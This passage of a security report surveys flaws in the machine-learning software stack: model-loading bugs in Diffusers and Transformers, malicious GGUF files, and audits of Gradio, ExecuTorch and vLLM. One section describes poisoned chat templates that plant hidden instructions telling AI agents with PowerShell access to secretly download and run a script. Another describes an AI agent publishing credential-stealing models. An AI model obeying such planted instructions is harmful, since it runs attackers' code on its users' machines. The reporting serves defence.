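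Several more were in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, which has about seven million downloads a month. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports on research by the firm Zafran Security. Diffusers checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so an attacker only had to make the two disagree:

- If the user didn't ask for a custom pipeline, the library turned Python's empty value, None, into text and looked for a file named None.py. The security check overlooked that file, but the loader ran it.
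- The library downloaded the configuration in one request and the rest of the model in another. An attacker who changed the configuration between the two could add code after the check had passed.
- One of three related variants skipped the check when someone loaded a copy of a model already on their own disk.

The timing-dependent attack had a window of about 0.3 seconds and worked only on a first download, so it was useless against a chosen person. But the owner of a popular repository could switch the configuration briefly, switch it back and expect to compromise at least one user. Diffusers 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026, moved the check to the step that loads the code, which removes the cause these flaws shared.

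The Transformers flaw that wrote a model author's Python file to disk before asking for consent came from the same separation. According to CERT Coordination Center, the library's main loading functions check the consent setting before they fetch any code, but the function for custom text generation fetched the code first. When the user later loaded a model they did trust, the library might pick up the refused file from the cache. Hugging Face learned of the problem on 4 August 2026 and had not released a patch when CERT published its note on 1 September.

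The setting is still useful despite these flaws. Most of them depended on a particular version or an unusual loading path, while an attacker who relies on users turning on trust_remote_code needs no flaw. Somebody tried this in November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that JFrog found an AI agent publishing fake language models whose configuration pointed to credential-stealing Python files. The agent's own machine ran the code 14 seconds after the first upload and sent its operator's keys to Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. One of the models contained no weights, so safetensors would have made no difference.

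### GGUF and its chat templates

GGUF is the format most people use to run a language model on their own computer. It dates from August 2023 and uses a single file, which holds a header, a table of metadata, a table of tensors, some padding and the weights, in that order. The program that opens the file, such as llama.cpp, supplies the code for the architecture, so a GGUF file can't make the program call a Python function by name.

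A malicious GGUF file can still attack the parser. In early 2024, researchers at Cisco Talos and Databricks reported memory-safety flaws in how llama.cpp and its underlying library read these files. To decide how much memory to set aside, the program multiplied the number of table entries given in the file's header by the size of an entry. A large enough number made the result overflow, as in the safetensors library before its audit. Without Rust's protection, the program then wrote past the end of the memory it had set aside, which might let an attacker run code.

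GGUF files also contain a small program called the chat template. A language model takes in a single piece of text, so the template joins the messages in a conversation and marks who wrote each one. The markers differ between model families. The template is written in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops that is used to fill in web pages.

Until May 2024, llama-cpp-python, a popular Python package for running GGUF models, processed these templates without restrictions, so a hostile one could run system commands (CVE-2024-34359). C++ programs such as llama.cpp use a limited template engine that doesn't use Python. A template there can only produce text, but that text is the model's input, and the user normally never sees it.

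### The malicious GGUF models of November 2026

In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (27 November 2026), a researcher using the name Düzgün reported five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. Other researchers had already shown in tests that a chat template could carry hidden instructions, but Düzgün knew of no earlier report of real attackers combining such a template with a program hidden in the same file.

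The account Mir2k uploaded two "uncensored" models, on 22 and 24 November, with a Windows trojan placed after the last tensor. Programs such as llama.cpp read only the parts of the file that the header describes, so the models worked normally. On 26 November the account replaced the harmless chat templates with ones that contained an instruction to start every answer with a Windows PowerShell command. If the user ran the command, it found the model file on the disk, extracted the trojan and started it. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency.

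The account timdedid targeted AI agents through its three models. When a message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction telling any agent with access to PowerShell to download a script and run it secretly. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

The "2400+ victims" in the report's title is misleading. Hugging Face had recorded 2,428 downloads by 27 November, but one person can download a file several times, and ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that loading the files infected nobody. A Mir2k victim had to run a strange command, and a timdedid victim had to be using an agent with permission to run one. Mir2k models downloaded before 26 November had a template without the trigger. Nobody has published a count of infected computers.

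The scan behind the report covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and, according to ThreatRoundup, analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) puts the number of GGUF repositories at 226,310. That is the better denominator, and it makes the five malicious models about one in 45,000. The report is about poisoned templates and data hidden in GGUF files, so it is not evidence that the other three million repositories are free of malicious pickles or Python code.

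Safetensors would have blocked the part of Mir2k's method that adds data after the last tensor, because its loader rejects such files, but not the part that uses the chat template, because safetensors models also have chat templates, stored in a separate text file.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), but an exact copy of a timdedid file was still available that day from Ollama, another site for downloading models. KIberblick adds that Hugging Face's virus scan only covers files smaller than 2 gigabytes, and a language model with nine billion parameters, like one of Mir2k's, is normally larger than that. Users can protect themselves from a hostile template by giving llama.cpp a template they have checked, to replace the one in the file. The template, unlike the weights, is short enough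 to read in a few minutes.

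## How much review the stack has had, 2023 to 2026

One researcher found the malicious GGUF models of November 2026 by scanning every public repository on Hugging Face. It is less clear who, if anyone, has searched the rest of the machine learning stack for flaws. Security researchers have long argued that too few people have. We can now test that argument against several published reviews, some of which include how long they took.

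### The argument and where it came from

The argument has four premises:

1. Most of the components are new, and developers have built them quickly.
2. They read untrusted files, answer untrusted requests or run on hardware that strangers share.
3. Few security experts have examined them.
4. Experts who do examine them find serious flaws within weeks.

If all these claims are true, the stack probably has many serious flaws that nobody has found yet. Hardly anyone disputes that the components are new or that attackers can reach them. The claims about experts need more evidence.

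Trail of Bits made the strongest version of the claim in its LeftoverLocals paper, writing that many parts of the stack "have not been rigorously reviewed by security experts". The evidence is fairly thin. The paper describes one kind of GPU leak and cites the firm's own review of YOLOv7 to support the statement that nobody had yet rigorously audited open-source models, but neither is a survey of who had reviewed what. The paper also points out that an open model still runs on closed GPU software, so outsiders can't check everything the model depends on. The firm called for a threat model for data on GPUs, work on where in the GPU software to specify security guarantees, and much more testing.

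Lohn (2021) had made a similar case earlier in *Poison in the Well*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It warned that spies or criminals could sabotage the datasets, models and libraries that ML developers share. Lohn found that ML libraries generally did not check a downloaded file's hash, a kind of checksum. Some of those that did check used MD5, an old method that lets an attacker make a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash. This mostly helps a dishonest publisher, who can prepare both files, because matching the hash of someone else's file is far harder. Lohn saw the missing checks as a sign that many libraries' developers did not take security seriously, but acknowledged that nobody knew exactly how serious the risks were.

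Sven Herpig's brief for the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (now called interface), *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain*, has much the same message. It makes eight recommendations, beginning with an approach based on conventional information security, and warns governments and companies against treating security as an afterthought. Both briefs focus more on whether people can trace and verify what they use than on bugs in particular programs, though Lohn did propose that the US government list the most critical components, have them evaluated, and pay for repairs.

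### Reviews of single projects

The review of YOLOv7 was small. Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) report in *YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review* that two consultants spent two engineer-weeks on the threat model and two others spent the same on the code. They reported twelve findings, one of which was that the project had no tests. Trail of Bits summarised the twelve as 11 vulnerabilities. The reviewers concluded that the code was unsuitable for security-critical uses such as self-driving cars. They noted that YOLOv7 was an academic prototype and that its developers had never promised it was ready for such uses, but companies had adopted it.

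One finding was a precursor to the later attacks through compilers. YOLOv7 prepared models for deployment by tracing, in which PyTorch runs a model on an example input and records the operations. If the model branches depending on its input, the recording contains only the branch the example took. The reviewers produced an input for which the original and traced models gave different outputs, and warned that an attacker could publish a model that misbehaved only after tracing.

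Hugging Face commissioned a review of Gradio, a library for putting a web page in front of a model, before releasing version 5 in October 2024. Gradio had more than six million downloads a month. Trail of Bits' *Hugging Face Gradio* (2024) records four weeks of effort and 27 findings, eight of them high severity. Trail of Bits' *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework* (2024) describes the worst one, which was in the service that gives a developer's app a public web address:

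1. Gradio asked a central server, run by the project, where to send the app's traffic.
2. That server's web configuration let outsiders reach services that should have been private to the machine.
3. One of these services controlled Docker, the software that runs containers. Anyone who could give it commands could start a privileged container and take over the whole server.
4. The attacker could then send every shared app's traffic through their own machine and record users' files and conversations.

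The flaw was unrelated to neural networks. Much of the server's code and configuration was left over from an earlier design, and Gradio's developers deleted it after the review. They also fixed the other problems found by the reviewers, who checked the fixes.

The largest of these reviews covered ExecuTorch, the part of the PyTorch project that runs models on phones and other small devices. Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren (2026) spent nine engineer-weeks on it in January and February 2026 and reported 42 findings, eight of them high severity, in *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment*. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a charity that arranges audits, commissioned the review and credits Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security, with helping to make it possible.

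Most of the findings involved a failure to check values in a model file. The commonest mistake was in bounds checks of the form

offset + size ≤ limit

where the file supplies the offset and size. The 64-bit sum can wrap around, as size calculations did in safetensors before its audit. Suppose the limit is 1,000, and a hostile file gives an offset of 2⁶⁴ − 100 and a size of 200. The sum should be 2⁶⁴ + 100, but the computer gets 100, which passes the check. The program then uses an offset far outside the data. A safe version first checks that size ≤ limit, then that offset ≤ limit − size, so nothing can wrap around.

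The reviewers' standard rules for Semgrep, a tool that searches code for suspicious patterns, found nothing in ExecuTorch. The reviewers then wrote five new rules based on mistakes its developers tended to make, and these found 26 more instances of problems already identified. A fairly simple fuzzer found 23 of the 42 findings, even though the project already had fuzz tests.

They also found that a developer tool in ExecuTorch, a PyTorch project, loaded files with unrestricted pickle in 2026, years after PyTorch had introduced its restricted loader.

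ExecuTorch's developers fixed most of the findings by June. They left one endless loop unfixed because its cause was in XNNPACK, another project's library. They also hadn't agreed on a maximum number of dimensions for a tensor, so a malicious file could still make the program request too much memory.

The firm X41 reviewed the source code of vLLM, a program for serving language models. CERT.UG's advisory on CVE-2026-48746 describes one flaw it found, published in June 2026. vLLM can require an API key for requests to paths that begin with /v1. To find the path, it rebuilt the URL partly from a field that the client supplied. A client could alter that field so that the rebuilt path no longer began with /v1, and vLLM would answer without requiring a key. The flaw was present in every version from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0 fixed it.

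### What a week of review finds

The results of the four Trail of Bits reviews with a known amount of effort are:

| Project | Year | Engineer-weeks | Findings | High severity | High severity per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| safetensors | 2023 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| YOLOv7 | 2023 | 4 | 12 | 5 | 1.3 |
| Gradio | 2024 | 4 | 27 | 8 | 2.0 |
| ExecuTorch | 2026 | 9 | 42 | 8 | 0.9 |
| Total | | 19 | 91 | 21 | 1.1 |

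Reviewers reported about one high-severity finding per engineer-week, which supports the claim that experts find serious flaws quickly. Safetensors is an encouraging exception, because it was a small library that its developers designed with security in mind.

The 19 weeks equal less than five months of one person's work, and much of the code remained unread. The reviewers of ExecuTorch didn't look in depth at the code for chips from Qualcomm, MediaTek, Samsung and several others, and they left out the parts that connect ExecuTorch to Android and iOS. They were "convinced that additional high-severity issues remain undiscovered".

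### Surveys of many projects

Two groups looked at many projects more briefly. In late 2024, Korczynski and Korczynski, of the security firm Ada Logics, began auditing 25 popular open-source AI projects with OSTIF and Alpha-Omega. The list included Transformers, llama.cpp and AUTOMATIC1111's image generator interface. They spent only four hours reading each project's code, 100 hours in all, but they also examined how its developers worked:

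| Practice | Projects, out of 25 |
| --- | --- |
| Automatic updates of dependencies | 11 |
| A security policy that explains how to report flaws | 9 |
| Any automated search of the source code for security flaws | 6 |
| Such a search on every change | 1 |
| Any fuzz tests | 2 |
| Consistent approval of changes by two other maintainers | 0 |
| Checks of signatures, checksums or origin for downloaded data | 0 |

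Requiring two approvals is demanding for a small volunteer project. The missing security policies are harder to excuse, because a policy can be a single page, and without one a researcher may have no private way to report a flaw.

Korczynski and Korczynski found ten AI-specific vulnerabilities. In one, an application joined several messages into a single text, as a chat template does, but didn't remove message markers from what users wrote, so a user could end their own message early and add a fake system instruction. Another, whose inclusion is debatable, was in an application that answered questions about uploaded documents. A hostile document could make it give harmful health advice. The researchers could not trace this to a line of code, and said that nobody yet had a way to prevent it. A conventional security review can identify that kind of weakness, but the project's developers can't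 patch it as they would a missing bounds check.

They also added fuzzing to one project written in a memory-unsafe language. The fuzzer has since found nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of them relevant to security, and it can keep running without taking up a reviewer's time.

Thirteen of the 25 projects had CVEs from the previous two years. Korczynski and Korczynski looked for earlier security work on the other twelve and found none, which supports the idea that a project may have no CVEs because nobody has examined it. They may have missed some, though. Safetensors was one of the 25 and had a public audit in 2023, so if it was among the twelve, they missed that audit.

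JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* reports 22 vulnerabilities found in 15 ML projects over a few months. It also counts 15 critical CVEs in two years for MLflow, a tool for tracking ML experiments, compared with two for Jenkins, an established program that builds and tests software. The second part of the report covers flaws in the programs data scientists use on their own machines and in libraries that handle supposedly safe model formats.

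### Bounties and contests

Bug bounties pay outsiders for each valid flaw, so a project can get some review without hiring a firm. They also attract people who send in anything that might earn money. The *vllm-project / vllm* page on huntr, a bounty site for AI software, shows five reports from late March 2026. Three were marked "not applicable" and two were duplicates. One of the three was about getting a Llama model to write malware, which isn't a flaw in vLLM. Five reports are too few to judge the programme by, but someone had to read and reject each one.

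Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for demonstrating new attacks, added an AI category in Berlin in May 2025. That category produced seven of the 28 previously unknown flaws demonstrated there, including the NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw that let a container image run code as root on the host. A contest focuses skilled people on a short list of products for a few weeks, and they need only one working attack to win. A successful attack shows that a product is vulnerable, but the absence of one may only mean that few serious entrants tried.

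### Parts that the reviews did not cover

None of these reviews covered PyTorch's main library, Google's JAX framework, the XLA compiler or NVIDIA's CUDA libraries. The ExecuTorch reviewers looked at ExecuTorch's own code for running models on CUDA, which is a much smaller target. Academic researchers have attacked several parts that these reviews left out, including NVIDIA's driver and GPU memory, but an attack paper usually follows one route into a system and need not list the routes the researchers didn't try.

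Outside reviewers can't read the source code of NVIDIA's closed libraries. They can still fuzz a closed program or examine its machine code, as the teams studying GPU buffer overflows did, but this takes much longer. Trail of Bits noted that AMD's GPU software, ROCm, is open, so outsiders can review it independently.

PyPI is a useful comparison because ML developers depend on it too. PyPI (2026) announced its second external audit in April 2026. Trail of Bits did the work and Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for it. The first audit was in 2023, so the second covered three years of changes. A second review of YOLOv7 or safetensors would be just as useful.

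Gradio shows why repeated reviews matter. Tenable's *Gradio* (2026) describes a high-severity flaw in a feature that simulates Hugging Face login so that developers can test an app on their own machines. If other people could reach the app, the server put the app owner's real Hugging Face token in the visitor's cookie. Either the reviewers in 2024 missed this feature or the developers added it later. Hugging Face's *A Security Review of Gradio 5* had warned that it is "impossible to prove the absence of security vulnerabilities".

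### Reasons to doubt the argument

JFrog's comparison between MLflow and Jenkins doesn't show that MLflow's code is worse. Jenkins is much older, and people had presumably found many of its worst flaws before the two years that JFrog counted. MLflow may also have attracted more bounty hunters in that period. Similarly, TensorFlow's total rose nearly sixfold in 2021 because researchers started fuzzing it heavily.

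Findings per week are a better measure because they account for the amount of searching. But no one seems to have given the same reviewers an ordinary program of similar size and age for the same length of time. The rate of one high-severity finding per week shows that these ML projects had serious flaws, but without that comparison it can't show that they had more than other software.

Lohn's example of a serious flaw in ordinary software is Heartbleed, which let attackers steal private data. It was in OpenSSL, an encryption library maintained by a handful of volunteers, and when it became public in 2014, at least 44 of the 100 most popular websites were vulnerable. Too little review is evidently an old problem for open-source software, which weakens any claim that ML developers are unusually careless. Gao and colleagues' comparison of developers' discussions had already cast doubt on that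 claim. But opening a hostile model in ExecuTorch is just as dangerous if other software is also poorly reviewed. The argument requires only that the ML stack has had too little review, whether or not other software has had more.

Security firms also have a commercial interest in saying that software needs more review. Trail of Bits turned the Gradio audit into a brochure, *Application security assessment* (2024), which includes praise from the customer and says that flaws in AI systems "differ significantly from traditional software bugs" and take a specialised team to find. The Gradio findings hardly support this, since most of the serious ones were standard web problems, such as a server that fetched any address a visitor gave it, or one that hosted uploaded files containing hostile scripts. Korczynski and Korczynski similarly found that only one of the earlier CVEs in their projects belonged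 to a class specific to AI, and even that was a traditional kind of flaw that could lead to prompt injection. An experienced web or C++ reviewer could probably have found most of these flaws without knowing much about neural networks.

The flaws can still be real despite the firms' interest. The developers of Gradio and ExecuTorch accepted the findings and changed their code. The firms' interest is a better reason to doubt broad statements about the field than to doubt a specific bug that has been fixed.

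Another objection is that companies review a lot of code privately. Google's own developers found some of the flaws in TensorFlow's 2022 advisories, and a company the size of NVIDIA surely has people testing its drivers. Even public reviews can be hard to find. One page on Trail of Bits' website lists only two public AI and ML assessments, of YOLOv7 and safetensors, totaling six weeks of work. It omits Gradio, which the firm files under application security. Trail of Bits' *SafeTensors* (2023) links to two more audits, for OpenAI and Google, from September 2026. Any estimate based on a few published reports is therefore too low.

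Private security work may be thorough, but users can't tell what it covered. ExecuTorch shows why it isn't safe to assume that it covered the obvious risks. Its developers had written fuzz tests and many ordinary tests, yet three outsiders found eight high-severity flaws in a month.

The selection of projects could bias the results in either direction. YOLOv7 was an academic prototype and an easy target. But Hugging Face asked for the Gradio review and had time to act on it, so its developers probably cared more about security than most. Projects whose maintainers never answer audit offers may well be less secure.

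### Whether the shortage is of review or of repair

In 2026 AI began to make searching for flaws much faster. Trail of Bits reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model, built a fuzzing campaign for zlib in a single day, work that had once taken skilled researchers weeks. zlib is a general compression library, but the method should also suit programs such as ExecuTorch and llama.cpp, which are written in C++ and read complicated files. Writing the fuzzer was a large part of a human reviewer's work, so the shortage of experts will matter less if a model can do it in a day.

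Maintainers still have to reproduce each crash, decide whether an attacker could use it, write a fix that doesn't break anything and release a new version. Suppose a team can handle five reports a week. It keeps up if outsiders send four, but if easier searching raises that to 20, the backlog grows by 15 a week and reaches 780 after a year. Some of those reports will be duplicates or mistakes, but the team has to read them to find out which.

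vLLM's maintainers were already short of help. The founder of OSTIF offered them a free security review on their public forum, as Derek_OSTIF, in *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*. One of the project's developers welcomed the offer but said that its greatest need was for "people who want to help out addressing the issues". OSTIF replied that it could work on the backlog of fixes as well. That seems a better offer than a review alone, because a list of unfixed flaws can be more useful to an attacker than to an overworked maintainer.

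The other projects had a mixture of problems:

- YOLOv7's maintainers never replied, so the review produced a public list of flaws and no repairs.
- GitHub automatically closed a report of a flaw in llama.cpp's RPC server because nobody had responded to it.
- ExecuTorch's developers repaired most of 42 findings in about four months. They knew what the problems were and had the people to fix them.
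- Twenty of the 25 projects in the Ada Logics audit used dependencies with known vulnerabilities, and five of them had at least 100 each. Many of these were in example code that users were unlikely to deploy.

A fix also has to reach the people running the software. In December 2023, researchers reported two serious flaws in Gradio that could expose secrets from apps on Spaces, Hugging Face's hosting service. Hugging Face promptly patched Gradio, but Security Boulevard's *Exploiting File Read Vulnerabilities in Gradio to Steal Secrets from Hugging Face* (2024) reports that people could still exploit the flaws on Spaces until shortly before the article appeared in June 2024. Someone had to update the apps or block the vulnerable versions, and another review or patch would not have helped.

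Popular open-source servers and libraries seem increasingly short of people to fix flaws, rather than to find them. This is probably less true of closed GPU libraries and data-centre accelerators, where a large company can pay for repairs but outsiders struggle to find flaws.

Cygan and colleagues advised ExecuTorch's developers to check every value as soon as they read it from a file, and to use shared functions that detect overflows. These practices can remove a whole group of flaws, including ones no reviewer has found. They also suggested using a memory-safe language such as Rust for the next generation of the library, although rewriting a large C++ program takes a lot of work and can introduce new mistakes.

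### What inventories and signatures can do

A March 2026 study by Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre and the innovation company Plexal approached the problem from the side of organisations that buy and use AI. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) recommends five next steps:

- adapt existing cybersecurity and supply-chain standards to AI
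- create regulatory, financial and reputational incentives for security
- train users, policymakers and decision makers
- bring existing guidance together and make sure people know about it
- define who is accountable for each part of the supply chain, possibly with a role for insurers and regulators

These are sensible but very general. None of the five specifically includes paying for code audits or maintainers' time, although financial incentives could cover both. Lohn's 2021 proposal for government grants to clean up ML libraries was closer to what vLLM's developers asked for.

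The study drew on a workshop and a survey of 18 people from 13 organisations. In the survey, 14 people (78%) said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. All 14 had signed up for a workshop on the subject, so the result doesn't measure how common the problem is across industry.

The study recommends AI bills of materials, which are inventories of the models, datasets and software in a system. An inventory is most useful after someone discloses a flaw. When CVE-2026-48746 became public, a company with an accurate inventory could search it for vLLM versions 0.3.0 to 0.21 and update them that day. A company without one would have to ask every team what software they were running, and might miss a forgotten trial server.

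The inventory cannot reveal an undiscovered flaw. The study also suggests using inventories to defend against poisoned training data, but they help less there. An entry can record which dataset a model was trained on, but not whether someone has tampered with that dataset. If investigators later discover the tampering, they can at least use the inventory to find which models to retrain.

Model signing lets users check that a model's files came from a particular publisher and that nobody has changed them. The publisher computes a hash of the files and signs it with a private key, and users verify the signature with the matching public key. This would catch a file altered on a mirror or in a shared cache.

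Signing models would not stop a malicious publisher, or an attacker who had stolen the publisher's key. The publisher of the Mir2k models could have put valid signatures on its files, including the trojan. Signing also doesn't make the program that reads the model safer. ExecuTorch would have mishandled a crafted file whether or not it was signed.

Users can partly protect themselves by pinning a model to one exact revision. reddotrocket's *Silent Injection* explains that Hugging Face's loading functions otherwise fetch the latest version, so an attacker who takes over an account can silently replace a model that people already trust. Pinning protects users who chose a clean revision before the attack, but they must still decide when to accept an update.

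Signatures help only if the loading program checks them. Korczynski and Korczynski found no such check in any of the 25 projects they reviewed, and few authors signed their uploads to Hugging Face. A hub or library could check signatures automatically and refuse a file whose signature had changed, so users would not have to understand the cryptography.
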